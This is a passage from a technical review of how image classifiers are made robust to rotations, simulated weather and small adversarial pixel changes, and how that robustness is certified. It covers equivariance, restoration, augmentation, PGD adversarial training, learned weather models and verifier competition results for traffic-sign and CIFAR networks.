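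In this experiment, a typical group-equivariant layer did about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer. The ordinary layers had 20 maps each, while the group-equivariant layers had 40 (10 filters in four orientations), and every map in one layer feeds every map in the next.

The method also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. Building in quarter-turns and mirror images reduced the error of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures and got 13.10% and 8.06%, which is still a clear gain. *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019), however, cites a report that too many rotation-equivariant layers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

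A traffic-sign classifier needs invariance to tilts of a few degrees, but full invariance to quarter-turns would make it give the same label to an arrow that points straight ahead and one that points right. Small tilts do not form a group, because repeating them produces larger rotations. Eighteen tilts of five degrees make a quarter-turn, so any group that contains the five-degree tilt also contains the rotation that changes the sign's meaning.

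### Averaging over a group

There is a simpler way to get exact invariance, and it works with any classifier. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network computes for image x, and let G be a finite group of transformations. Run the network on every transformed copy of the image and average:

p̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ p(g(x)), summed over all g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Now replace x by h(x), where h is any member of G. The sum then runs over the images g(h(x)). Because G is closed, "h, then g" is again a member of G, and because h has an inverse, each member turns up exactly once as g varies. The terms are the same as before in a different order, so p̄(h(x)) = p̄(x).

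Suppose a network gives the label "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 for a photograph in its four quarter-turn orientations. The average is 0.5, whichever of the four is the input. Averaging guarantees only that the output is stable under these rotations. If the network does badly on the three rotated copies, their errors also make the prediction for the upright photograph worse.

Averaging over the whole group requires one run of the network per group member, so four runs for quarter-turns and eight with mirror images. Zhang gives 1,024 runs for all wrap-around shifts of a 32 × 32 image, and by the same count a 224 × 224 image needs 50,176. Averaging over a random sample of the group takes less computation but no longer guarantees invariance. The proof also applies only approximately to real camera shifts, since part of the scene leaves one edge of the picture and new content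 enters at the other.

### Why weather does not form a group

In the simple fog model described earlier, fog multiplies each pixel of the scene by a factor t and adds grey. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, use this model to make test images and calculate t from the distance d to the object and the density β of the fog:

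t = exp(−β · d).

With β = 0.02 per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast, and a sign 150 metres away keeps 5%.

In principle, subtracting the added grey and dividing by t recovers the clear pixel, but a camera that records 256 brightness levels isn't precise enough for this. At t = 0.05, the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 levels, so shades that were up to about 20 levels apart can become identical. Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies the camera's noise by 20.

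Transformations that add fog do not form a group. Applying one after another gives thicker fog, but none of them removes fog. The averaging proof therefore fails, and averaging can reduce the effect of fog without eliminating it. Suppose we average the network's output over three copies of each image, with 0, 1 and 2 units of fog added. For a clear photograph, the copies have densities 0, 1 and 2. For a photograph taken in one unit of fog, they have densities 1, 2 and 3. If "stop" has probability 0.95 at density 0 and 0.30 at density 3, the two averages differ by (0.95 − 0.30)/3, or about 0.22.

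Snow is harder to undo because a flake in front of the sign hides what is behind it. Many different scenes can therefore produce the same picture, so no inverse exists even in theory. There are also too many possible snowfalls to list. Just 20 identical flakes in 1,000 possible positions have more than 10⁴¹ arrangements. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) similarly distinguishes fog, which mainly lowers contrast, from rain, snow and hail, whose effects vary over time and across the picture and are harder to remove.

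### Removing style from the features

One substitute is to treat weather as a style. Research on redrawing photographs in the style of a painting found that a table of numbers called the Gram matrix can be used to separate an image's colours and textures from its layout. The entry in row i, column j is the product of feature maps i and j at each position, summed over all positions. The sum does not depend on where things are, so the matrix records which features occur together and how strongly, but not the layout.

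Rebut, Bursuc and Pérez (2021), in *StyleLess layer*, use this to train driving networks without any images of bad weather. They first train a network on its task in the normal way. Then they insert small extra layers at several depths and continue training with the loss

task loss + 0.1 · Gram loss.

The Gram loss is 1 if the new layers leave the Gram matrices unchanged, and falls as the layers reduce them. The task loss stops the layers from deleting everything. Training with both losses from the start was unstable because the network had not yet learned any style to remove.

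The main test was to mark out road, vehicles and people in street scenes. For each class, the area where the network's marking overlaps the correct one is divided by the area covered by either, and the score is the average over classes.

| Test images | Ordinary network | With StyleLess layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original street scenes | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| Simulated fog | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Simulated rain | 55.2% | 69.9% |

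Part of the gain also appears on the original scenes, so it is fairer to compare how much the weather lowers each network's score. Fog lowered the ordinary network's score by 6.8 points and the modified network's by 3.4. Rain lowered them by 29.6 and 17.5 points. In a separate test of object detection in fog, the average score rose only from 24.7 to 26.6.

These tests used only simulated weather, on street scenes from the same collection as the training images. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, as Rebut and colleagues note, and no amount of training will let a filter on the features recover an object that is completely hidden. The method also treats colour as style, although the meaning of a traffic light depends partly on colour, and only the task loss discourages the filter from removing it.

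### Cleaning the image first

The other substitute is a restoration network R, which developers typically train on pairs of images of the same scene with and without haze or rain. They then give the recognition network f the input R(x) instead of x, hoping that f(R(T(x))) = y. Restoration can help only by making the image more like those f was trained on. It cannot add information about the scene, so it cannot help f distinguish two signs that fog has made identical.

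Recent experiments largely fit this account. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) tested a detector trained only on clean aerial images, and restoration recovered 75.7% of the accuracy lost to simulated degradation. Pouladi and colleagues tested restoration on detectors trained with and without fog. The detectors, in three sizes, had to find small drones against the sky in five densities of simulated fog. Restoration consistently helped the detectors trained on clear images, whose errors were mostly missed drones, but did not bring them back to their clear-weather performance. It made little difference to the detectors trained with fog and sometimes made them worse.

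They also tracked drones in videos. The scores below are for one video in the densest fog. A perfect score is 1, and missed drones, false alarms and mistaking one object for another lower it. All six detectors scored 1 on the clear version of the video.

| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | all clear | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Smallest | half foggy | 0.566 | 0.663 |
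| Smallest | all foggy | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| Next size up | all clear | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Next size up | half foggy | 0.578 | 0.108 |
| Next size up | all foggy | 0.771 | 0.759 |

The fall from 0.578 to 0.108 comes from only one video and may be an outlier, but other work is consistent with it. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which restoring images first generally did worse than training on bad-weather images. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which visually restored images did not necessarily give the best detection.

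One reason is that developers usually judge restoration by how closely the whole picture matches the clear original. A 10 × 10 pixel sign fills 0.02% of a 640 × 640 image, so a method can smear the sign and still score well. *Restore What Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which better picture scores did not lead to better recognition, and warns that restoration can distort the details that identify a person. Presumably it can also distort a digit on a speed-limit sign.

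Developers can instead train the restoration network to help a recogniser. *UniRestore* (2025) did this with a ResNet-50 and reports that the ResNet-50's accuracy improved by 20.01% on degraded images from a collection not used in training. A second recogniser, of a different design and also not used in training, improved by 15.96%. Developers can also adapt the recogniser to the restored images. According to the review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), the choice of haze-removal method mattered much less when researchers did this with aerial photographs, though this adaptation means the recogniser has itself been trained on images that were originally hazy.

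## Training on perturbations known in advance

Developers can also leave the image as it is and train the recognition network on perturbed examples. They need perturbed images with reliable labels and a rule for choosing which ones to train on. A formula can produce rotated or noisy images. There is no good formula for making a photograph of a sign in sunshine look as if it was taken in a snowstorm, so some researchers train a second network to do it.

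### Random changes during training

Data augmentation is the simplest rule. Whenever the training procedure reaches an image x with label y, it draws a perturbation T at random from the perturbation set and trains on T(x) with the same label y. Over many passes through the data, this lowers

(1/N) · Σ (average over T of loss(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)),

which corresponds to average-case accuracy. It works with any network and usually adds little to the training time.

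The label copied to an altered picture must still be correct. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) introduced a dataset of more than two million pictures of 14 types of traffic sign, some from Belgian street videos and some from a game engine. They used the film-effects program Adobe After Effects to add rain, snow, haze, lens dirt and other degradations at five levels of severity. When they added flipped copies of signs to the training set, accuracy fell by 6.78%. They attribute this mainly to the asymmetry of traffic signs, which include "no left" and "no right".

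The variety of the added images also matters. Temel and colleagues added 3,080 degraded images to the training set in two ways. When the images were degraded copies of only 20 photographs per sign type, all already in the training set, average accuracy fell by 0.45%. When they came from the game engine and showed 220 different views per type, accuracy rose in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and degradation, with an average gain for each classifier of between 0.2% and 2.9%. The classifiers were small even for 2017, but the experiment shows that adding more rain and snow to the same few photographs may not help.

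### Training on the worst change

A random draw is unlikely to hit one of the few directions in which a tiny change causes an error. Adversarial training therefore replaces the average over perturbations with a maximum. Write w for the network's weights and Δ for the set of all pixel patterns δ whose values lie between −r and r. The training problem is

minimise over w: (1/N) · Σ (maximum over δ in Δ of loss(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)).

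The inner problem looks for the pattern that harms the current network most, and the outer problem changes the weights to reduce that harm. The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use moves uphill, towards a higher loss:

1. Start with δ = 0 or a small random pattern.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign at each pixel shows whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss.
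3. Change every value of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the range from −r to r back to the nearest end of the range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example ten times, and then update the weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

Suppose the perturbation limit r is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the step size α is 0.01. If brightening a pixel keeps raising the loss, the change to that pixel grows to 0.01, 0.02 and then 0.03 over the first three steps. The fourth step would take it to 0.04, so the procedure cuts it back to 0.031.

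The worst pattern changes whenever the weights change, so it isn't obvious that step 5 lowers the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If the loss is smooth and δ is the worst pattern, the gradient with respect to the weights at x + δ gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. PGD finds only a good candidate for the worst pattern, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. However, the loss under attack fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

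### Random noise or worst-case noise

The two rules have different benefits and drawbacks, which Zhang and colleagues measured for 229 networks. The table gives some of their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The method in the third row trains on the largest losses among many random draws, which is a practical version of the probabilistic objective described earlier. The hybrid method in the last row runs several PGD searches per image and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

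| Training method | Clean images | Under attack | Random noise of size 0.03 | Random noise of size 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 3 |
| One random noise pattern per image | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 3 |
| Largest losses among random patterns | 89.9% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 30 |
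| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves accuracy under random noise "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random noise. But their noise scores leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise. The noise columns above multiply their scores by clean accuracy to estimate accuracy on all test images. By these estimates, adversarial training is about ten points worse than training with a single random pattern at noise of size 0.03, and it takes ten times as long. It does better only when the noise is much stronger than that used in training.

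Part of adversarial training's advantage also depends on which random noise the developers chose. A network trained on Gaussian instead of uniform noise correctly classified 79.6% of all images under uniform noise of size 0.12, about the same as adversarial training. Under Gaussian noise of the same size, adversarial training was still ahead, at roughly 77% to 66%. Adversarial training also transferred less well from training images to test images. The PGD network's accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points higher on its training images than on test images.

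The first three methods are unsuitable if someone is searching for inputs that make the network fail, because their entries in the "under attack" column are zero. If the noise is random and its strength is known, training with one random pattern per image takes less computation and gives higher accuracy.

### Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe snow

Suppose a white snowflake covers a dark part of a sign and raises a pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.95. This change of 0.75 is about 24 times the usual limit of 8/255, so snow lies far outside the set Δ that adversarial training normally covers.

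Raising the limit to 0.75 would make the requirement impossible to meet, as shown earlier, because every possible image is within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey picture and the enlarged sets for different signs would therefore overlap. Most images in the enlarged sets also look nothing like snow, because Δ lets every value in the image change independently. In a real snowfall, the flakes have similar sizes and colours and drift in the same direction, so a few numbers describe most of the variation between snowfalls, whether light or heavy.

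In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) therefore replace x + δ with a variation model G(x, z). G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns the same scene under another condition. One value of z might produce a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. They found that eight numbers in z were enough for 64 × 64 pixel images of traffic signs, which contain 12,288 values each.

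Sometimes G can be written by hand. For rotation, z is an angle. For changing the background of a white handwritten digit, z is a colour, given as three values, and G puts that colour wherever the original pixel is nearly black. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, z) = x + z, in which z has as many numbers as the image.

### Learning to add snow from unpaired photographs

To learn G for snow, Robey and colleagues need one collection of clear images and one of snowy images. The collections do not have to show the same signs, and the images do not need labels. This is a large practical advantage because hardly anyone has photographs of the same scene that differ only in the weather. The training aims to make the distribution of G(x, z), for random clear images x and random z, match that of the snowy collection.

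They use MUNIT, an existing design for translating between image collections. An encoder network splits each image into a content code, which should describe the sign, and a style code, which should describe the conditions. A decoder network rebuilds an image from the two codes. Another network learns to distinguish the decoder's snowy images from real images in the snowy collection, and the decoder learns to make this harder. To add snow to a clear image, they compute its content code, combine it with a random style code z and run the decoder for snowy images.

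A model can match the two distributions without preserving the label. Suppose each collection is half stop signs and half yield signs. A model that turned every stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every yield sign into a snowy stop sign, would match the snowy collection perfectly, but every image it generated would have the wrong label. Separating content from style discourages such swaps but doesn't rule them out. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

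They tested how much the quality of G matters by training it to change the contrast of photographs of house numbers. They saved copies of G at eight points during training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without augmentation. Accuracy on high-contrast images rose as G improved.

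### Three ways to choose the weather

Once G is available, the training problem has the same form as before:

minimise over w: (1/N) · Σ (maximum over z of loss(f_w(G(xᵢ, z)), yᵢ)).

Robey and colleagues give three ways to handle the inner maximum. All three also train on the original clear images.

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws z at random and trains on the result, without looking for a maximum. The original version can use several draws per image.
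- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k values of z and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) applies PGD to z instead of the pixels. It takes T steps that raise the loss and keeps z within its allowed range. This works only if G is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how small changes in z change the image.

Suppose three random draws turn a clear image of a stop sign into three snowy ones, with losses of 0.2, 1.1 and 0.6. MRT trains on the second image, which has the highest loss. MDA with a single draw trains on one of the three at random, so its average loss is about 0.63. MAT might start near the third image and reach a z with a loss above 1.1, or it might stop at a local maximum with a lower loss.

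The pseudocode for MRT compares draws for a whole mini-batch (the group of images processed in one step) rather than for each image. It draws a z for every image, adds up the losses, repeats this k times and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. In a batch of 64 images, easy and hard draws mostly cancel out, so the selection raises the loss per image only about an eighth (1/√64) as much as picking the worst draw for each image would. MRT in this form should therefore behave much like MDA.

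Researchers disagree about whether a search is worth the computation, even for simpler perturbations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that random augmentation did little against the worst rotations and shifts. Gradient steps were also ineffective because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the researchers trained on the worst of ten random draws.

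Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, studied 24 transformations, including simulated snow, clouds and fog, and also had little success with gradient steps. In their comparison, however, training on one random draw per image gave about the same protection as training on the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation. They measured protection by taking the worst of 50 draws for each test image, so the result isn't due to testing only the average case.

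Sehwag and colleagues then trained one network on ImageNet, applying a randomly chosen transformation to each image at each step. Its accuracy under the worst of 50 draws, averaged over the 24 transformations, was 50.0%, compared with 21.4% for a baseline trained without augmentation. They saw no loss of accuracy on unmodified images. The gain over a normally trained network is probably smaller, because normal training includes some augmentation. The 50.0% average does not measure the share of images classified correctly under all 24 transformations.

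The 2020 experiments with house numbers also support using methods that need little computation. When the brightness changed, MDA with one draw reached 81.7% accuracy, and MRT with 20 draws had the best result, 83.2%. MAT reached 81.9% with one gradient step but between 75.6% and 79.9% with five or more.

### Snow and rain on traffic signs

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, January 2026) compares these methods on the CURE-TSR signs. The researchers trained a small network, with two convolutional layers and two further layers, on 19,610 undegraded images of 32 × 32 pixels. They used two MUNIT-type variation models, one for severity 2 and one for severity 5. MRT used ten draws and MAT used ten gradient steps.

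The comparison included three methods without a variation model: plain training on undegraded images, adversarial training on the pixels with a limit of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, and AugMix, which mixes several simple image operations at random. Every method except plain training added the loss on each clear image to the loss on one perturbed copy. The researchers trained each network five times with different random seeds and tested it on 3,334 images at each severity.

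The table gives the average results at severity 5, the most extreme, with the variation model trained for the same severity.

| Training method | Snow: accuracy | Snow: calibration error | Rain: accuracy | Rain: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | below 70% | above 30% | 57.9% | above 30% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | below 70% | above 30% | 54.0% | above 30% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 32% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
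| MDA | 76.1% | about 20% | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| MRT | 76.2% | about 20% | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| MAT | 75.8% | about 20% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

Models trained adversarially on pixels did worse in rain than models trained normally. This fits the geometric argument above, since the set that PGD searches does not include rain. It also limits what one can conclude from the PRBench results, where adversarial training helped against random pixel noise, which is much closer to the perturbations it trains on.

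In snow, the three model-based methods perform almost equally. MDA and MRT have nearly identical scores, as expected if the 2026 code also selects draws by mini-batch. In rain, MDA is only 1.3 points better than plain training and MRT only 1.6, while MAT is 4.9 points better. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tried starting MAT's search from a random draw or from the worst of ten. At severity 5 in rain, the worst-of-ten variant reached 60.1%, less than ordinary MAT.

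The severity of the training weather mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On rain of severity 5, MAT reached 70.2% accuracy when trained with a variation model for rain of severity 2, which was 7.4 points more than with the model for severity 5. MDA gained 6.9 points from the same change and reached 66.1%. MAT's lead over MDA was smaller, at 3.6 points with the severity 5 model and 4.1 points with the severity 2 model. The 4.1-point lead was statistically significant (p = 0.016). MDA and MAT did not differ significantly in three further tests at severity 5, which measured accuracy in snow and calibration in both rain and snow.

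Surprisingly, training on mild rain works better in heavy rain than training on heavy rain does. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues say only that the best severity depends on the type of corruption. This may be because the heavy-rain images show too little of the signs. Temel and colleagues note that their simulated rain covers much of a sign even at level 1. A variation model trained on level 5 may learn to distort the sign as well as change the weather, and the classifier would then train on images that no longer match their labels. In snow, MRT instead did two to three points better at severity 5 with the harsher variation model. A developer therefore couldn't have known in advance which severity to use for rain. The 70.2% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from several settings compared on the test images themselves.

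The better calibration is useful but far from sufficient. If the MAT network was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 20.6% with 62.8% accuracy means that its average confidence in heavy rain was about 83%. A car that slows down only when confidence is low would often not slow down. The same calculation gives AugMix an average confidence of 84%, although it classified fewer than one sign in three correctly. Any method had much less to gain in mild snow (severity 2), where pixel-wise adversarial training reached 96.6% accuracy and the best hybrid reached 97.2%.

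MAT took the most training time, followed by MRT and then MDA. Even MDA was slower than adversarial training with ten PGD steps, presumably because the variation model takes more compute to run than such a small classifier. The training method does not affect how much compute the classifier needs after training.

### How far the comparison carries

The network and the images are tiny by current standards, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues say that larger networks and other generators might behave differently. They also replaced AugMix's original loss, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on different altered copies of an image, with the summed cross-entropy loss they used for the other methods. The score of 29.7% is therefore weak evidence of how AugMix performs as its developers intended it.

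A larger problem is that the variation model, G, learned from the same kind of snow and rain that appears in the test. After Effects generated the weather in both sets of images, so the comparison measures how well G reproduces that program's effects. AugMix and pixel-wise adversarial training had no access to such images. The results support the claim that unlabelled images of the expected condition are useful, but they don't show that G would help with real snow.

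The five seeds show only how much the results vary when the same training starts from different random numbers. Temel and colleagues took the real-world signs from only 49 video sequences and reserved about 30% for testing, so the 3,334 test images come from roughly 15 videos. Another 15 videos could give noticeably different scores, and running more seeds would not reveal this. The 14 sign types are also a narrow selection. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a much broader dataset, points out that many sign types are hard to recognise because they are rare, and that high accuracy on a benchmark does not necessarily carry over to real roads.

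The earlier experiments by Robey and colleagues showed larger gains on the same dataset. In snow, plain training reached 52.0% and MDA 74.5%, a gain of 22.5 points. In rain, plain training reached 62.6% and MAT 75.3%, a gain of 12.7 points. The 2026 gain in rain was 4.9 points with matched severity and came close to the older figure only with the milder variation model (12.3 points). Both studies used the same network design and type of variation model, but the 2020 results distinguish only between "no snow" and "snow", so the severities may differ.

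An older experiment suggests that the gain depends heavily on the kind of snow used in training. Robey and colleagues also trained a variation model on the simulated snow of ImageNet-C, used it to add snow to CURE-TSR signs, and trained classifiers on the result. The best classifier reached 62.2% accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs, 10.2 points above plain training. This was less than half the gain from a model that had learned CURE-TSR's own snow. Real snow differs from both kinds, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to what a developer can expect, though it was still measured between two types of simulated snow.

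A variation model can also help at severities beyond those it learned from. In one test, the model learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifiers were tested at level 5. MRT reached 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze, while networks trained directly on labelled images at levels 0 and 2 reached 60.9% and 47.5%. This comparison is stricter than the one with plain training because these networks did have examples of the weather. The results suggest that G adds something the original level-2 images lack, perhaps because it can put many different snowfalls on the same sign.

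Images with two perturbations at once remained hard to classify. Applying one variation model after another raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 8.4% to 23.2% for changed contrast with fog, and from 53.3% to 58.3% for changed brightness with snow.

Not all of the older comparisons are reliable. On 50 ImageNet classes, the 2020 paper gives AugMix an accuracy of 1.1% in snow and 0.56% under changed brightness. Random guessing would score 2%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline. In fog, AugMix did better than MDA, scoring 29.1% to MDA's 24.6%.

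### Generated weather for driving

Image and video generators have improved greatly since 2020, and researchers now use them to alter whole street scenes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) includes a test on real bad weather, which the traffic-sign studies lack. The researchers used simulated pairs of clear and bad-weather scenes to train a network that turns real clear photographs into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They then trained a second network to mark out roads, vehicles and other objects, using clear photographs and the generated ones but no real bad-weather images. On real photographs of adverse conditions, its overlap score was 78.57%, which was better than the original network's and close to those of the best methods at the time.

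Video generators can also keep the weather consistent from frame to frame. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a driving world model, a network that generates realistic driving video, to turn clear footage into rainy or snowy footage and back. The generated effects include tyre splashes, moving wipers and reflections on wet roads, which a filter over a single image does not produce.

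They also lacked paired footage and solved this problem in stages. First they took real videos of bad weather and used image-editing tools to make an artificial clear version of each. The generator learned to turn the artificial clear version into the real bad-weather one, so its target was always real weather. But the artificial clear videos lacked sun glare and motion blur. The researchers therefore used the trained generator to add weather to real clear videos, then trained it on the reverse task of removing that weather to recover the real video. The reverse generator then made more realistic clear versions of the real bad-weather videos, which replaced the artificial ones in further training.

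The old labels remain valid only if the scene stays the same. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese company Xiaomi that balances strong weather effects against preserving safety-critical objects, so that developers can reuse existing annotations. Ning and colleagues added a reward for preserving the scene. A separate network marks the lane lines, pedestrians and vehicles in both the original and the generated video, and the reward rises with the overlap between the two sets of markings.

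This reward does not cover traffic signs. If the generator changed "50" to "60" on a small, distant sign, the reward would stay the same, but the training label would be wrong. A developer would need to check signs separately, for example by asking people to read a sample of them. The researchers also compute the reward only when the generator runs without an instruction to change the weather, because bad weather hides objects from the marking network and makes comparisons between clear and snowy videos unreliable. They assume that a generator that preserves the scene in this mode will also preserve it when it adds a snowstorm.

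The benefit of training on generated images is easy to overstate, even when the images are faithful. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that earlier studies usually trained first on generated data and then on real data, which gave their networks twice as many training passes as the baseline. Doubling the baseline's passes made the advantage of the generated data negligible. The paper reports that its own generator improves detection and tracking at equal training length, with generated samples making up less than 2% of the data.

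The CURE-TSR comparison has a mild form of the same flaw, since plain training used one image per step and the other methods used two. This difference is unlikely to explain the results, because AugMix and pixel-wise adversarial training also used two images and both did worse than plain training in rain.

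## What can be proved about known and unknown perturbations

The accuracies in the previous section were measured only on perturbed images that somebody generated. A certificate covers every image in a perturbation set, including those that nobody tested. Researchers can now compute certificates against small pixel changes for many images, but they can certify against weather only relative to a formula or a model of the variation. There are also theorems for perturbations that nobody described in advance, but these need other assumptions.

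### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

A search such as PGD can miss harmful patterns. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD fails, but a change that pushes some pixels past a rounding boundary may still flip the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many published defences.

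VNN-COMP is an annual competition between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems in which the designers hid harmful inputs where PGD rarely finds them. The most successful verifier found harmful inputs in 45 of the 60 problems. PyRAT, which came third overall, found them in seven.

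### Interval bounds through a small network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it. Take two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, each of which may change by up to 0.1, and a network that computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2.

The network returns "stop" if the margin is positive and "yield" otherwise. The low end of each range uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For 2x₁ − x₂, this gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

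| Quantity | Original image | Range under the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − 2x₂ | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| margin | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The margin is always positive, so no allowed change can turn "stop" into "yield". According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes only two passes through the network.

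If the constant is 0.45 instead of 0.2, the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.05 and the certificate fails, although the true minimum is 0.05 and the network still returns "stop" for every allowed input. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₂ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₂ = 0.3, and no image has both values. In a deep network, such gaps between the bound and the true minimum build up from layer to layer.

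Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that training can remove much of this slack. If the training loss uses the worst case within the intervals, the weights adapt until the bounds are tight. But developers have to increase both the perturbation radius and the weight of the interval loss gradually, and the 2019 paper reports that finding a good schedule for a new dataset takes many experiments.

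Verifiers can also split a problem into cases. In the example, if x₁ − 2x₂ is at most zero, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. If x₁ − 2x₂ is positive, x₁ must be above 0.6 and x₂ below 0.35, so h₁ is at least 0.85 and the margin is at least 0.3. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. However, each split can double the number of cases, and a network may have many thousands of such units.

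### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers combine case splitting with bounds that track how values depend on shared inputs. They also give results for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained for certification with a recent method based on interval bounds. The best-performing verifier could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

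| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

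Because the undecided images may or may not be robust, the worst-case accuracy at radius 2/255 lies between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide CIFAR-10 network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust.

Certification also lowers accuracy on clean images substantially. The certified network reached 57.19% on clean images, compared with 94.19% for the large network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness*. At radius 8/255, the certified network's 35.49% is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while the other network's 48.27% under attack is only an upper bound.

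Results were much worse on the competition's traffic-sign problems. These 45 problems cover nine photographs from the German dataset, three for each of three small networks, with each photograph tested at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 (presumably brightness levels out of 255). The networks use weights of only +1 and −1 in their main layers, a design meant for hardware with little computing power. Two classify about 95% and 96% of unperturbed German test images correctly, and the third 81.54%. The best verifier proved none of the 45 properties, refuted 36 and left nine undecided.

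A refutation is a perturbed image that the network mislabels, and the organisers rerun the network to check it. At least 36 of the results therefore reflect weaknesses in the networks rather than in the verifiers. The number of proofs has also not always been zero. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list several traffic-sign problems as proved in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, although their results also show a penalty for another verifier on the same problems.

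Such disagreements matter because a certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. In 2026 the organisers penalised eight of the 13 verifiers at least once for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software used to run it. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

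### Randomised smoothing

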